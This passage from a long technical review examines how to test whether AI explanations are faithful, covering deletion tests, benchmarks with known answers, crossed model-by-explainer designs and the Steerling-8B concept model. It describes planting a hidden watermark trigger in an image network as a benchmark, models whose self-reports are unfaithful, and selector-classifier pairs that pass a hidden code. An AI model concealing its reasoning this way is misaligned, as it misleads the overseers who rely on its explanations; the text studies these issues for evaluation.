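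Some researchers consider this kind of training necessary for any valid test. In their paper on Steerling-8B, Madsen and colleagues call an attribution faithful only if it predicts the effects of a particular kind of change to the input and the model's training included inputs changed in that way. By this definition, a deletion test on an ordinary network is invalid, however carefully the tester chooses the baseline value.

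The earlier paper on masked language models by Madsen and colleagues avoids the problem of testing one network and using another. Developers include masking when they first fine-tune the model for its task, so the model they test is the one they release. This didn't lower accuracy on complete texts in any of 16 datasets, although training took longer. The paper also checks whether masked texts are unusual for the model by comparing the activations they produce with those from randomly masked validation texts. Only the models trained on masked texts passed consistently. This check can find unusual inputs, but passing it doesn't prove that there are none.

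The disadvantage is that the method can't compare a model before and after masked training. Madsen and colleagues consider the test invalid for models without this training, so they report no faithfulness scores for them and can't directly measure how much the training improves explanations.

The best way to compare two models is to give both the same masked training. If the explainable network still scores higher, masked training alone can't be the reason. The result applies to the networks people use only if developers release the fine-tuned versions.

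Even after the same fine-tuning, the networks may not be equally well adapted to missing patches. In the earlier figures, removing the most damaging patch lowered the B-cos network's accuracy much more than ResNet-50's, while BagNet lost only 13 percentage points. Hesse and colleagues attribute such losses to the removal of important information, but the B-cos network may also have adapted less well to missing patches.

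### Tests with known answers

Researchers can also design the task so that they know what a correct explanation should contain. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) removes body parts from computer-generated birds. *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses a hand-built network. *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) uses a network trained to respond to a hidden trigger.

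| Test | What the tester knows | What the tester assumes |
|---|---|---|
| FunnyBirds | how removing each body part affects the network | body parts matter separately |
| AttributionLab | every step of the network's calculation | hand-built networks resemble trained ones |
| Backdoor test | what made the network change its answer | only the trigger caused the change |

FunnyBirds has 50 species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. A program can draw the same bird without its beak, so removing a part doesn't leave a grey hole. The training pictures also include birds with missing parts. The main test of correctness works like the single-deletion score, but with five body parts instead of 16 patches. Hesse and colleagues also report accuracy and how often a network ignores objects in the background, because a network that reacts to the whole picture could score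 well with an explanation that highlights everything.

The published scores run from 0 to 1, but converting them back to correlations allows a rough comparison with the results on photographs:

| Network, with its best explainer | ImageNet photographs | FunnyBirds |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.255 | 0.18 |
| B-cos ResNet-50 | 0.314 | 0.38 |
| BagNet | 0.797 | 0.52 |
| ViT-B/16, a vision transformer | lower than ResNet-50 | 0.58 |

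The B-cos network beats the ordinary ResNet-50 on both FunnyBirds and photographs. Its lead on FunnyBirds is 0.20, and retraining changed the correlation by at most about 0.06 in the networks that Hesse and colleagues checked, so chance is an unlikely explanation. BagNet also beats ResNet-50 on both, but its lead is smaller on FunnyBirds, where the vision transformer scores higher than BagNet. The transformer did worse than ResNet-50 on photographs, so a ranking of architectures on artificial birds can't replace a test on natural images.

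A tester who designs the data still needs to check that the network uses the intended features. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on pictures in which objects in the centre and at the edge both mattered for the label. The network reached 100% accuracy but used only the objects at the edge. A faithful explanation would highlight only the edge, and a test based on the design of the data would mark it as incomplete. The removal test in FunnyBirds avoids this mistake because it measures how each part affects the trained network's output.

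AttributionLab avoids it by not training the network at all. Its main network recognises certain colours, counts the pixels of each and picks the most common one, so every pixel of those colours matters equally. Zhang and colleagues can also add connections that react unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, as a trained network might react to a grey patch. They ranked explainers by how well they matched the known answer and compared this with the rankings from three common metrics:

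| Metric | Correlation with the true ranking | With unpredictable reactions added |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-n | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Yoshikawa and Iwata's case for ID-ExpO relied partly on sensitivity-n, the most reliable of the three metrics in the AttributionLab tests. Insertion, one of the scores they trained on, was almost unrelated to the truth when the network reacted unpredictably. This gives limited support to their use of sensitivity-n as a check, because AttributionLab ranked explainers on a hand-built network and didn't compare trained networks. Zhang and colleagues present AttributionLab as a basic check. An explainer that fails on such a simple network isn't reliable for every network, but one that passes may still fail on a trained network.

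The backdoor test uses trained networks and doesn't need artificial pictures. Yang and colleagues add a trigger, such as a watermark, to some training images and change their labels. The network learns to give the new label when the trigger is present, and did so in up to 100% of cases. The tester then takes an image with the trigger and replaces the pixels that the explanation ranks highest with the corresponding pixels from the clean image. If those pixels cover the trigger, the original prediction should return. One score divides the resulting change in the logit by the full difference in the logit between the clean image and the one with the trigger, so multiplying a network's logits by a constant doesn't affect the score.

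Yang and colleagues object to the retraining in tests like ROAR. Their method also retrains the network to plant the trigger, but it then uses the same network for the whole test. They acknowledge that images with a partly removed trigger may still differ slightly from those the network was trained on.

To compare an explainable network with an ordinary one, a tester would have to plant the trigger in both and check that it works equally well in each. The results would show whether the explanations reveal a strong, planted shortcut, but they might not apply to normal predictions, which can depend on many weaker signs spread across a photograph.

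### Testing the metrics themselves

Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, proposed a way to test metrics, which they call diagnosticity. It is the probability that a metric prefers the more faithful of two explanations. For a metric F and explanations u and v,

D(F) = P(F scores u as more faithful than v, given that u is more faithful than v).

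Since nobody knows for certain which of two explanations is more faithful, Chan and colleagues pair the output of real explainers with random numbers. They assume that the real explainer is almost always better. If the chance that it is worse is less than ε for each pair, the error in the estimate is also less than ε.

Chan and colleagues tested six metrics on 8,000 pairs of explanations for each combination of three text collections and two networks. On BERT, a widely used language model, comprehensiveness rated the real explanation higher in 76.7% of cases on average, and sufficiency did so in 73.6%. A metric that only checks whether removing the top-ranked word changes the predicted class did so in just 8.1%, because the class usually stays the same and the two explanations tie. Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency. However, Zhao and Aletras ran a similar check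 in which normalised versions of these two metrics rated the real explanation higher less than half of the time, so the result seems to depend heavily on the details.

High diagnosticity on one model doesn't guarantee it on another. LIME's combined score was 0.42 higher than that of random highlights on Hsia and colleagues' original film-review classifier, but only 0.05 higher after they added the case detector. Researchers comparing a specially trained model with an ordinary one therefore need to measure diagnosticity on both.

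Even perfect diagnosticity on two models doesn't show that a metric can compare them, because each test compares two explanations of the same model. Comprehensiveness can rank explanations correctly on each of Edin and colleagues' linear models, yet it gives exact explanations a higher score on one than on the other. Comparing models f and g requires the probability that a metric scores explanation u of f above explanation v of g when u is more faithful to f than v is to g.

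Later work has replaced random explanations with more realistic bad ones. Azzolin and colleagues did this with graph networks trained to give irrelevant explanations. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, edited what a language model believes. For example, they made one copy of a model believe that Rihanna is a researcher and another that she is a lawyer. Both copies answered "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons, so an explanation faithful to one was unfaithful to the other. They tested seven metrics for written explanations on two language models, and all seven often failed to beat a random baseline. The unfaithful explanations were coherent and supported the right answer, so this test is harder than spotting random numbers. The test depends on whether the edits changed the models' reasons.

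*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) comes closer to a test that can compare models. It studies language models known to describe their decisions either faithfully or unfaithfully. For each model, it calculates how much each internal component contributes to making a decision and to reporting on it, and measures how similar the two sets of contributions are. The average similarity was 0.34 for the faithful models and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.36 for the difference.

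Scores varied more among the faithful models, with a standard deviation of 0.26, compared with 0.10 for the unfaithful ones. If the scores in each group roughly followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen faithful model would score higher than a randomly chosen unfaithful one about 82% of the time. The measure can therefore separate groups of models, but a developer who used it to compare one model from each group would pick the wrong one almost one time in five.

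## How much of a score is due to the explainer, the model or their joint training?

A test can rank two models correctly without showing why one scores higher. The hypothetical explainable classifier scored 0.60 and the ordinary one 0.30. Suppose both scores came from the same explainer, A, and developers had used A to train the explainable classifier. That training may have made the classifier easier to explain in general, or only easier for A to explain. A tester can start to separate these possibilities by adding a second explainer, B, and scoring every model with every explainer. Statisticians call this a crossed design.

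### Scoring every model with every explainer

| | Explainer A | Explainer B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Model trained with A | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Gain from training | 0.30 | 0.08 | **0.22** |

If S(f, e) is the score of model f with explainer e, the table contains three effects:

model effect = S(trained, B) − S(ordinary, B) = 0.08

explainer effect = S(ordinary, A) − S(ordinary, B) = 0.02

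interaction = gain through A − gain through B = 0.30 − 0.08 = 0.22.

The ordinary model scores 0.28 with explainer B, and adding the model effect, the explainer effect and their interaction gives 0.60. The model effect is the gain from training when the model is paired with B, which had no part in that training. The explainer effect is A's advantage over B on the ordinary model, which wasn't trained to suit A. The interaction is the additional gain that appears only when the trained model is paired with A, so it is an estimate of co-adaptation. Here it makes up almost three-quarters of the total gain.

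Statistical software often computes the model effect as an average over explainers, which would be 0.19 here, the mean of 0.30 and 0.08. That average includes half of the interaction. A paper that reports a mean gain over several explainers, including the one it trained with, therefore overstates the model's effect.

The interaction is also noisy, because it combines four scores. If each score has an independent standard error of 0.05, the standard error of the interaction is 0.10, and 0.22 is only about twice that. Training each model several times from different random starting points would show how much the scores vary.

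A model trained with B would be a useful third row in the table. If each trained model scored best with the explainer used in its training, we couldn't claim that either training method makes models easier to explain in general. Yoshikawa and Iwata fine-tuned separate networks with LIME and with Grad-CAM, so they already had the models for such a table.

### What a random explainer adds

The tester should also score both models with a random ranking of the pixels. Suppose this ranking scores 0.20 on the ordinary model and 0.27 on the trained one. A random ranking explains nothing, so 0.07 of the gain comes from how the trained model responds to partial images. B's advantage over the random ranking rises only from 0.08 on the ordinary model to 0.09 on the trained one, so subtracting the random scores removes almost all of the model effect. The interaction is still 0.22 because the subtraction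 lowers both explainers' scores on a given model by the same amount.

Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023), in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, ran this check on self-explaining graph networks by comparing each explanation with a random part of the graph of the same size. They used an unfaithfulness score where 0 is best. On the MUTAG molecules, the ProtGNN network scored 0.00, but so did random explanations of it. Another network, PIGNN+P, had a worse raw score than ProtGNN, at 0.12, but did better than its random explanations, which scored 0.18. That difference is small compared with the variation between the five runs. On a second set of molecules, explanations from the GISST network scored 0.22, worse than the 0.15 for random ones.

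A random explanation has to match the real one in shape as well as size, because Song and colleagues found that the shape of the removed area strongly affects the result. If A produces smooth heat maps, the tester should compare them with smooth random maps.

### The choice of B and the choice of scale

The split depends on which explainer is used as B. If B works much like A, a model that has adapted to A will suit B too, and some of the co-adaptation will be counted as a model effect. For example, if B is a close relative of A that scores 0.29 on the ordinary model and 0.50 on the trained one, its gain is 0.21 and the interaction shrinks from 0.22 to 0.09, although neither the models nor A has changed. This case is plausible because Dembinsky and colleagues saw much better transfer between gradient-based explainers than to LIME.

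If B is a poor explainer, the error is in the opposite direction. B may miss a real improvement in the model, and a tester using the table would then mistake that improvement for co-adaptation. Testers should therefore use several held-out explainers that work in different ways and report the range of results.

The size of the interaction between model and explainer depends on the scale, because the interaction is a difference between differences. Suppose an ordinary model scores 0.30 and 0.20 with two explainers, and a model trained to be explainable scores 0.60 and 0.40 with the same two. The gains are 0.30 and 0.20, which suggests an interaction of 0.10. But both scores doubled, so there is no interaction if gains are measured as ratios, and neither scale is obviously the right one.

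If training raises the score with explainer A and lowers it with explainer B, the interaction remains under any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores. Such a reversal is therefore much better evidence of a pairing effect than two gains of different sizes.

### When the explainer is part of the model

In some models, the explainer can't be replaced by LIME or Grad-CAM without changing the predictions. Lei and colleagues' classifier, for example, receives only the words that its selector picks. The tester can still apply the crossed design to such a model by training it twice and swapping parts between the two trained copies.

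The coloured graphs that Azzolin and colleagues describe make a good test case. One network signals "red" to its classifier by selecting the green node, and its mirror image does so by selecting the violet node. Each is always right, but swapping their parts gives this result:

| Accuracy | Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Extractor 1 | 100% | 0% |
| Extractor 2 | 0% | 100% |

Every row and column averages 50%, so the two extractors perform equally well on average, as do the two classifiers. Accuracy depends entirely on which extractor is paired with which classifier. If the extractors had highlighted the red and blue nodes that decide the answer, the swapped pairs should have remained accurate.

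Two runs can arrive at the same code by chance, and the swap then won't detect it. With two equally likely codes, two runs agree half of the time, but four runs all agree only one time in eight. More runs won't help if something in the data favours the same code every time. The swap can also fail for harmless reasons. If the classifier uses the extractor's internal numbers instead of the original input, a second classifier may have learned a different internal format.

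Another option is to freeze one part and retrain the other. A new classifier trained on a frozen selector's selections can learn the same code, so it isn't an independent check. It would have to train on random selections instead, as EVAL-X does. Freezing the classifier and training new selectors tests the classifier. If the new selectors also pick punctuation, the classifier itself rewards the code.

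A tester can compare stages of training without extra training runs by using saved copies of the model. At each stage, the tester can measure accuracy on the selected words with both the model's own classifier and an evaluator like EVAL-X. If both accuracies rise, the selections probably contain more real evidence. If accuracy rises only with the model's own classifier, the selector and classifier are probably adapting to each other. Pairing an early selector with a late classifier is less informative, because a code between them may form early and persist for the rest of training.

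### Input gradients in ordinary and adversarially trained networks

Adversarial training makes a network robust to small input changes designed to fool it, and it also affects the network's explanations. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) studies this effect using input gradients, which rank pixels by how strongly a tiny change in each would affect the logit.

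They kept only the top-ranked k% of pixels in each image, or only the bottom-ranked k%, and trained a new network on each version. Their score is

DiffROAR(k) = accuracy with the top k% − accuracy with the bottom k%,

which averages 0 for a random ranking. On CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, ordinary ResNets scored below 0 when k was under about 40%, so the pixels with the largest gradients were less useful than those with the smallest. Adversarially trained networks scored above 0, and larger attacks during training raised the score further. For three other architectures at k = 20%, the ordinary networks scored roughly −5, 2 and 1 percentage points, and the adversarially trained ones about 15.

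This is close to a freeze-and-retrain test, because the rankings stay fixed while a new network replaces the original. The gain therefore can't come from the original network's unusual responses to missing pixels. But the test shares the weaknesses of ROAR, and Shah and colleagues ran it only on versions of the input gradient, so it can't show on its own whether the networks became easier to explain in general or only easier to explain with gradients. The distinction matters because adversarial training uses input gradients to construct its attacks.

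Another of their experiments comes closer to a crossed design. Each image had a handwritten digit in one half and an uninformative pattern in the other, in random order. Ordinary and adversarially trained networks were both 99.99% accurate, and blanking out the pattern changed almost no predictions, so they must have relied on the digit. Input gradients and five other explainers highlighted the pattern as well as the digit on ordinary networks, but stopped highlighting the pattern on adversarially trained ones. One of the five, occlusion, covers up patches of the image and doesn't use gradients.

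I think this is good evidence of a model effect, because the improvement appears with different kinds of explainers. It doesn't show how large the effect would be on ordinary photographs.

The experiment also shows why the model matters. When Shah and colleagues always put the digit in the top half, explanations of ordinary networks highlighted only the digit. They conclude that the earlier explanations had marked places where a digit could appear in other images. For a simplified version of the task, they prove that a very wide network can classify every input correctly and still have equally large gradients at every such place. Such a gradient accurately describes how the network would react to a change, but most users would take it to mean that the network relied on the pattern there.

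### Three networks and six explainers

*EvalAttAI* (Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) tested every combination of three models and six gradient-based explainers. The models were an ordinary ResNet-18, a ResNet-18 trained on noisy images, and a Bayesian neural network, which represents uncertainty in its weights. It also scored random noise as an explanation for each model, and divided each explainer's score by the score for random noise.

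Deletion and insertion gave contradictory results. Grad-CAM came first of the six explainers on insertion for all three networks, but fifth or last on deletion. The order of the explainers also depended on the network. On deletion, the plain input gradient came fifth on one ResNet and last on the other, but second on the Bayesian network. Such reversals are a sign that explainer and network interact, although the ranks don't show how large the differences are.

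Nielsen and colleagues therefore proposed their own test, EvalAttAI, which doesn't remove any pixels. It repeatedly adds a faint copy of the heat map to the image, x → x + 0.1a, and measures how quickly accuracy falls. They tested it on CIFAR-10 and three collections of medical images. No network was the most explainable across all explainers and datasets, but the Bayesian network did best when paired with the plain gradient.

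There are two reasons to be careful with this result. First, the test favours the gradient because it takes small steps, and the gradient is by definition the direction in which a small step changes the output fastest. Nielsen and colleagues expected it to win. Second, the random baseline adds Gaussian noise to the image, and one of the ResNets was trained on images with Gaussian noise. If that network resists the noise better, dividing by its random result makes every explainer look better on it.

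The scores depended on which explainer was paired with which network, even though none of the three networks was trained with any of the explainers. Some interaction can therefore arise without joint training. A tester who finds an interaction of 0.22 should compare it with the interactions between models and explainers that never trained together, and attribute only the excess to co-adaptation.

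### Comparing explainers at the same layer

The explainer effect can be misleading too, because explainers don't all explain the same amount of the model. Testers usually apply Grad-CAM to the last layer that still has a spatial layout, so it explains only the short final part of the network. Integrated gradients usually explains the whole network, from the pixels onwards. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) compares explainers at the same layers, using the same kind of test as Gairola and colleagues, with four photographs tiled into a grid.

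Integrated gradients did poorly when applied at the pixels but about as well as Grad-CAM when applied at the final layer. The same trend held in seven networks. Grad-CAM's apparent advantage was largely due to its easier task of explaining at the final layer rather than at the pixels. Comparing one model explained at its final layer with another explained at the pixels would have the same flaw.

Rao and colleagues also found an interaction between explainer and model, which they traced to batch normalisation layers. These layers rescale the signals inside a network. ResNets have them, but the standard VGG19, an older image network, doesn't. Blurring the heat maps of an explainer called input-times-gradient greatly improved its results on the standard VGG19 but not on ResNets, and it didn't help on a VGG19 with batch normalisation. Blurring helped integrated gradients on both VGG19 and ResNets.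 A developer who changed the normalisation along with the explainability training could easily credit the training with an effect of the normalisation.

The test with tiled photographs mainly measures whether an explanation points to the right place. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022), an earlier version of the work, also used networks in which some photographs couldn't affect the output. Highlighting one of those photographs is certainly an error, but the test can't check how an explainer ranks the pixels within the right photograph.

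| Study | Model effect | Explainer effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues, DiffROAR | mixed with the interaction | not tested | not tested separately |
| Shah and colleagues, digits and patterns | visible with six explainers | little difference reported | no sign of one |
| Nielsen and colleagues | no consistent effect | depends on the metric | yes, without joint training |
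| Rao and colleagues | not the aim | much smaller at the same layer | yes, from batch normalisation |

None of these studies trained a model with one explainer and then swapped in another, so none measures co-adaptation directly.

### Does a perfect score mean the same for every model?

The metric is a third factor in the design, alongside the model and the explainer. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, show that many metrics for graph networks follow one formula. For sufficiency, it is

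Suf = the average, over allowed changes to the rest of the graph, of d(original output, new output),

where d measures the difference between two outputs. The metrics differ in d and in which changes they allow. Azzolin and colleagues prove that, for some networks and graphs, two choices of allowed changes can give results as far apart as the scale permits.

They also scored three networks with different kinds of changes. The scores below run from 0 to 100, with higher being better:

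| Network | Familiar graphs: swap and remove | Familiar graphs: remove only | Unfamiliar graphs: swap and remove | Unfamiliar graphs: remove only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LECI | **81** | 82 | 83 | **88** |
| GSAT | 78 | **84** | 76 | 79 |
| CIGA | 65 | 73 | **85** | 86 |

"Swap" means replacing the rest of the graph with part of another one, and "remove" means deleting random links. Each network ranks first in at least one column. Several gaps are within the variation between runs, but CIGA's rise from 65 to 85 is large. A crossed design with only one metric could attribute such a difference to the model even if another metric would reverse it.

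A perfect faithfulness score can mean different things. Azzolin and colleagues call an explanation strictly faithful if no change outside it affects the output and every change inside it does. They study ordinary graph networks that are injective, meaning that different inputs always get different internal representations. They prove that when such a network makes a yes/no classification of a whole graph, and the allowed changes only remove parts of the graph, the only strictly faithful explanation is the entire graph. Because this is true of every such network, a perfect score provides no information about what a particular one has learned.

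This result may not apply to self-explaining networks, because their classifier is supposed to use only the selected part of the input. A small, strictly faithful explanation is then possible, at least in theory. If an ordinary network and a self-explaining one both have to give short explanations, only the self-explaining one might be able to get a perfect score. Its higher score would be due to the model, and wouldn't show that the ordinary network's explainer was badly designed.

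Information often leaks into the classifier from parts of the graph outside the explanation. Azzolin and colleagues changed individual parts of the networks to stop this and retrained them. One change was to compute the final summary of the graph from the explanation alone. On the datasets where they expected short explanations to make sense, this improved faithfulness in 10 of 15 cases. Another was to force the scores of unselected links to exactly zero. On one set of molecules, this raised the faithfulness of a network called RAGE from 33 to 46. On an artificial dataset, it lowered GSAT's faithfulness from 61 to 24 and its accuracy from 92% to 53%. The same change can therefore help one model and harm another, which is a reason to be wary of crediting a high score to a single component.

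*Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) shows that, under idealised assumptions, several popular designs reach the lowest possible loss by selecting the smallest part of a graph that gets the same answer from the classifier. For example, one classifier might check whether a graph has any links, and another whether every node has a link. When both answer "yes", any single link is a smallest explanation for either, so a user can't tell from the explanation which classifier produced the answer.

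If the graph has several links, the explanation also gets a faithfulness score of 0 for the first classifier. Removing the highlighted link leaves the others, so the answer doesn't change and the link counts as unnecessary. The extractor did what it was trained to do. The low score comes from a mismatch between the training goal and the metric, so a better extractor wouldn't fix it.

### The case for scoring the pair

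Many developers would object that nobody deploys a model with an explainer it wasn't designed for. A doctor who uses the classifier trained with A will see explanations from A, and if those explanations are faithful, it doesn't matter to the doctor that B would have done worse. When a selector and a classifier always run together, how well each would do alone may seem even less relevant. Nielsen and colleagues come close to this view, since their main positive finding is about one network with one explainer.

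A pairing effect can also be a real advantage. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, an explainer built from the same language model as its target learned to explain the target's internal features from less data than one built from a different model. The mismatched pair's lower score shows only that good explainers can be specialised, and doesn't suggest that the matched pair is exploiting the test.

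I think the objection is right when someone has to choose between finished systems for a fixed use. What matters then is the pair's score, and splitting it into effects would add little. But the score has to come from a metric that wasn't used in training, because the objection only justifies adapting a model to its explainer, not to the metric. If developers trained the classifier on insertion with A, its 0.60 on insertion may be a poor measure of the explanations the doctor sees. If it also does well with A on a held-out metric that suits both systems, the doctor has a reason to prefer it.

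The pair's score can't show on its own that a training method makes models easier to explain. In the invented example, that claim would rest on the 0.08 gain through B, which the random explainer reduced to 0.01. The pair's score is also not enough if the model or the explainer is likely to change. A hospital may fine-tune the classifier on its own patients' data, or an outside auditor may use a different explainer. The 0.22 that depends on the original pairing could then disappear, so the hospital would have to score the new pair before relying on its explanations.

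## What do explanations that are exact by construction prove?

Testers usually have to estimate how well an explanation matches a model. Some developers try to avoid this by making the explanation part of the arithmetic that produces the output. The company Guide Labs built Steerling-8B this way. Its attributions perfectly predict the effects of certain edits, but an attribution that does this can still have a misleading label or leave out whatever decided the answer.

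### An output that is a sum

An additive concept bottleneck sits just before a language model's final layer. It gives each concept an activation, a number for how strongly the concept is present, and each concept has a fixed effect on every word the model could produce next. The logit of a candidate word y is then

logit(y) = φ1(y) + φ2(y) + … + φn(y) + ρ(y),

where φc(y) is the activation of concept c multiplied by its effect on y, and ρ(y) is the remainder.

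Suppose that a model with three concepts is completing the sentence "The players walked onto the …" and is considering the word "court":

| | Activation | Effect on "court" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 0.8 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Law | 0.3 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| Weather | 0.5 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| Remainder | | | 0.4 |
| Logit | | | **3.0** |

Switching off "sports" lowers the logit from 3.0 to exactly 1.0, which is the drop of 2.0 that the attribution predicts. Switching off "law" as well lowers it to 0.1. Concepts can't interact after the bottleneck, so their effects on the logit are always additive. The same calculation works for every other word's logit, so the edit's effect on the model's probabilities is also predictable.

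This guarantee applies only from the bottleneck onwards. The sum can't be used to predict the effect of removing "players" from the sentence, because the layers that turn the text into activations aren't additive. The guarantee also covers only one prediction at a time. In a longer text, an edit may change an early word, which changes the activations for later words.

The sum would be exact even if the concepts were useless. Steerling-8B calculates the remainder by subtracting the concepts' part from the model's internal state, then adds the two back together. If random vectors replaced the three concepts above, they might contribute 0.1, −0.5 and 0.2, and the remainder would be 3.2, so the total would still be 3.0. As long as the remainder stayed fixed, removing any of the three would still change the logit by exactly the predicted amount. An ordinary language model could be split up in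 the same way.

Steerling-8B depends on its concepts because of how it was trained. Madsen and colleagues gave it labelled examples of each concept and randomly switched off parts of the remainder, at a rate of 10% at first and 30% later.

### Five conditions for inherent interpretability

Madsen and colleagues don't treat an exact sum as enough. They call a model inherently interpretable only if it meets five conditions for a given kind of attribution and a given set of edits:

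| Condition | What it requires | What supports it in Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | the concepts are part of the computation that produces the output | the design |
| Agreement | the attribution predicts an edit's effect to within a set tolerance | the design, but only for edits at the bottleneck |
| Validity | training prepared the model for this kind of edit | the training, which needs checking for each kind of edit |
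| Interpretation | each concept's description matches what its activation encodes | evidence from people and tests |
| Coverage | the concepts account for at least a set share of the prediction, and developers report the remainder | measurement |

The paper groups nativeness, agreement and validity under causal faithfulness, which is about whether the numbers are right. It groups interpretation and coverage under semantic faithfulness, which is about whether the descriptions are right and whether the concepts explain enough of the output.

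Guide Labs' attempts to steer the model show why validity needs checking. The team steers by adding a concept's vector to the model's internal state in several layers before the bottleneck. The addition then passes through ordinary layers, so the exact sum doesn't predict its effect. After the main training run, roughly a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the team added their vectors. These were less common concepts, and the team attributed the failure to the model never having seen such additions in training.

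The team also asked a language model to judge steered text on 72 concepts, with scores from 0 to 2. Steering scored 1.07 for expressing the concept and 0.97 for text quality. Putting the concept's description in the prompt scored 0.91 and 1.59. Further training that included such additions raised the steering scores to 1.25 and 1.06.

An outside study, *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), replaced Steerling-8B's concept activations with chosen values. According to its full title, mechanistic methods "cannot correct language model errors despite near-perfect internal representations". Knowing exactly how an edit will change a logit therefore doesn't mean the edit will fix a mistake. However, the study describes all of the model's concepts as medical, while Guide Labs classifies only 8% of them as medical.

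Attributions to input words are less certain than attributions to concepts. Steerling-8B was trained to fill in masked words, so inputs with missing words resemble its training data. But its word attributions use integrated gradients, which follow a path from a mask to the real word. The points between them are blends of the two, and training included only whole masks and whole words, although the paper describes the path as made up of states the model was trained on.

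### How does Steerling-8B compare with ordinary models?

The authors work for Guide Labs, which builds such models and offers Steerling-8B to users, so the company has an interest in the results. It has also released the model, so others can test it.

Guide Labs created the concept labels by having a language model write short tags for 44 million passages. The team grouped the tags into 33,732 named concepts and trained a classifier to find them in the rest of the training text. Steerling-8B also has about 101,000 unnamed concepts, which it learned without labels. Its main training run covered 1.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and it trained on a further 150 billion tokens that included more mathematics and code.

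Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six models of similar size without a concept bottleneck averaged 57.8%, with scores from 48.2% to 67.3%. They were trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute, and all of them are old by 2026 standards. The gap was wider after Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B to follow instructions. That version averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, while five comparable models averaged 45.4%.

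The models behind these figures also differ in their data and compute, so the figures don't show how much the bottleneck hurts performance. A better comparison is the team's series of smaller models, trained with and without the bottleneck on the same data. For standard language models, loss scaled as compute to the power −0.060 without the bottleneck and −0.070 with it. For models that fill in masked words, as Steerling-8B does, the exponents were −0.053 without it and −0.072 with it.

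Madsen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck imposes a small penalty that stays fixed as models scale. They warn that the curves are steeper partly because using the same size of concept list for every model makes the smallest ones do badly. The bottleneck takes up about 89% of the parameters in a model with ten million, but only 4% in Steerling-8B.

### Four metrics that only concept models have

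The paper measures interpretability in four ways. Concept loss is the error in detecting labelled concepts. Independence loss measures the overlap between the named and unnamed concepts. Concept contribution is the share of the output that comes from concepts rather than from the remainder. Alignment is a language model's rating, from 1 to 5, of how well the words a concept promotes most strongly match its label.

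| Steerling-8B | After main training | After further training | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
| Concept contribution (higher is better) | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Alignment (higher is better) | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

In the smaller models, all four metrics improved as compute increased. Curves fitted to these results predicted that Steerling-8B, before instruction training, would have a concept contribution of 0.915 and an alignment of 3.87. The measured values were 0.876 and 3.77.

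The predictions for independence loss were much less consistent. A curve based on compute alone predicted 2.16, while one that treated model size and the amount of data separately predicted 0.62. The measured loss was 1.55, lower than the first prediction but higher than the second. Instruction training then nearly doubled the loss, and the team doesn't know why.

The paper argues that a model trained for interpretability should be measurably more interpretable than one that wasn't. But its scaling results for the four metrics include only models with a concept bottleneck. None of the metrics applies directly to an ordinary model, because it has no concept activations.

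A tester could create the missing parts by fitting the same 33,732 concepts to an ordinary model's internal state and treating whatever they don't capture as the remainder. The tester could then compute each metric, but a bad score might only mean that the tester fitted the concepts badly. To guard against that, the tester would have to try several ways of fitting them. The tester would also have to limit how many concepts are active, since Steerling-8B uses at most 160 for each prediction. Without such a comparison, the trends show only that larger concept models do better than smaller ones on these metrics, not whether a concept model is easier to explain than an ordinary model of the same size.

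### What can the remainder hide?

The formula for concept contribution is

contribution = (|K| + |U|) / (|K| + |U| + |R|),

where K, U and R are the amounts that the named concepts, the unnamed concepts and the remainder add to a word's logit. Guide Labs averages this over many predictions.

Because the formula includes unnamed concepts, a high score doesn't mean that people can understand most of the output. If K = 1, U = 7 and R = 1, the score is 0.89, although the named concepts supply only a ninth of the total. Training also pushes the unnamed concepts to reproduce whatever the named ones leave out. They could end up supplying most of what the remainder would otherwise supply, which would raise the score without helping people understand more of the output. Removing the remainder would make the score 1.0 by construction, but Guide Labs kept it because removing it reduced the model's capability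 too much.

Even a small remainder can decide the answer. Suppose the concepts add 8.0 to the logits of both "he" and "she", while the remainder adds 1.0 to "he" and nothing to "she". The concept contribution is 0.89 for "he" and 1.00 for "she", so both words look well explained. But "he" is more likely only because of the remainder, and if these were the only two options, "he" would have a probability of 0.73. A user who read only the list of concepts would not learn why "he" is more likely.

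Coverage would be more informative if it measured the difference between the chosen word and its closest alternative. In this example, the concepts explain none of that difference. Developers would also need to report the worst cases, because average coverage can be high even when some predictions depend mostly on the remainder.

### A correct number with a misleading label

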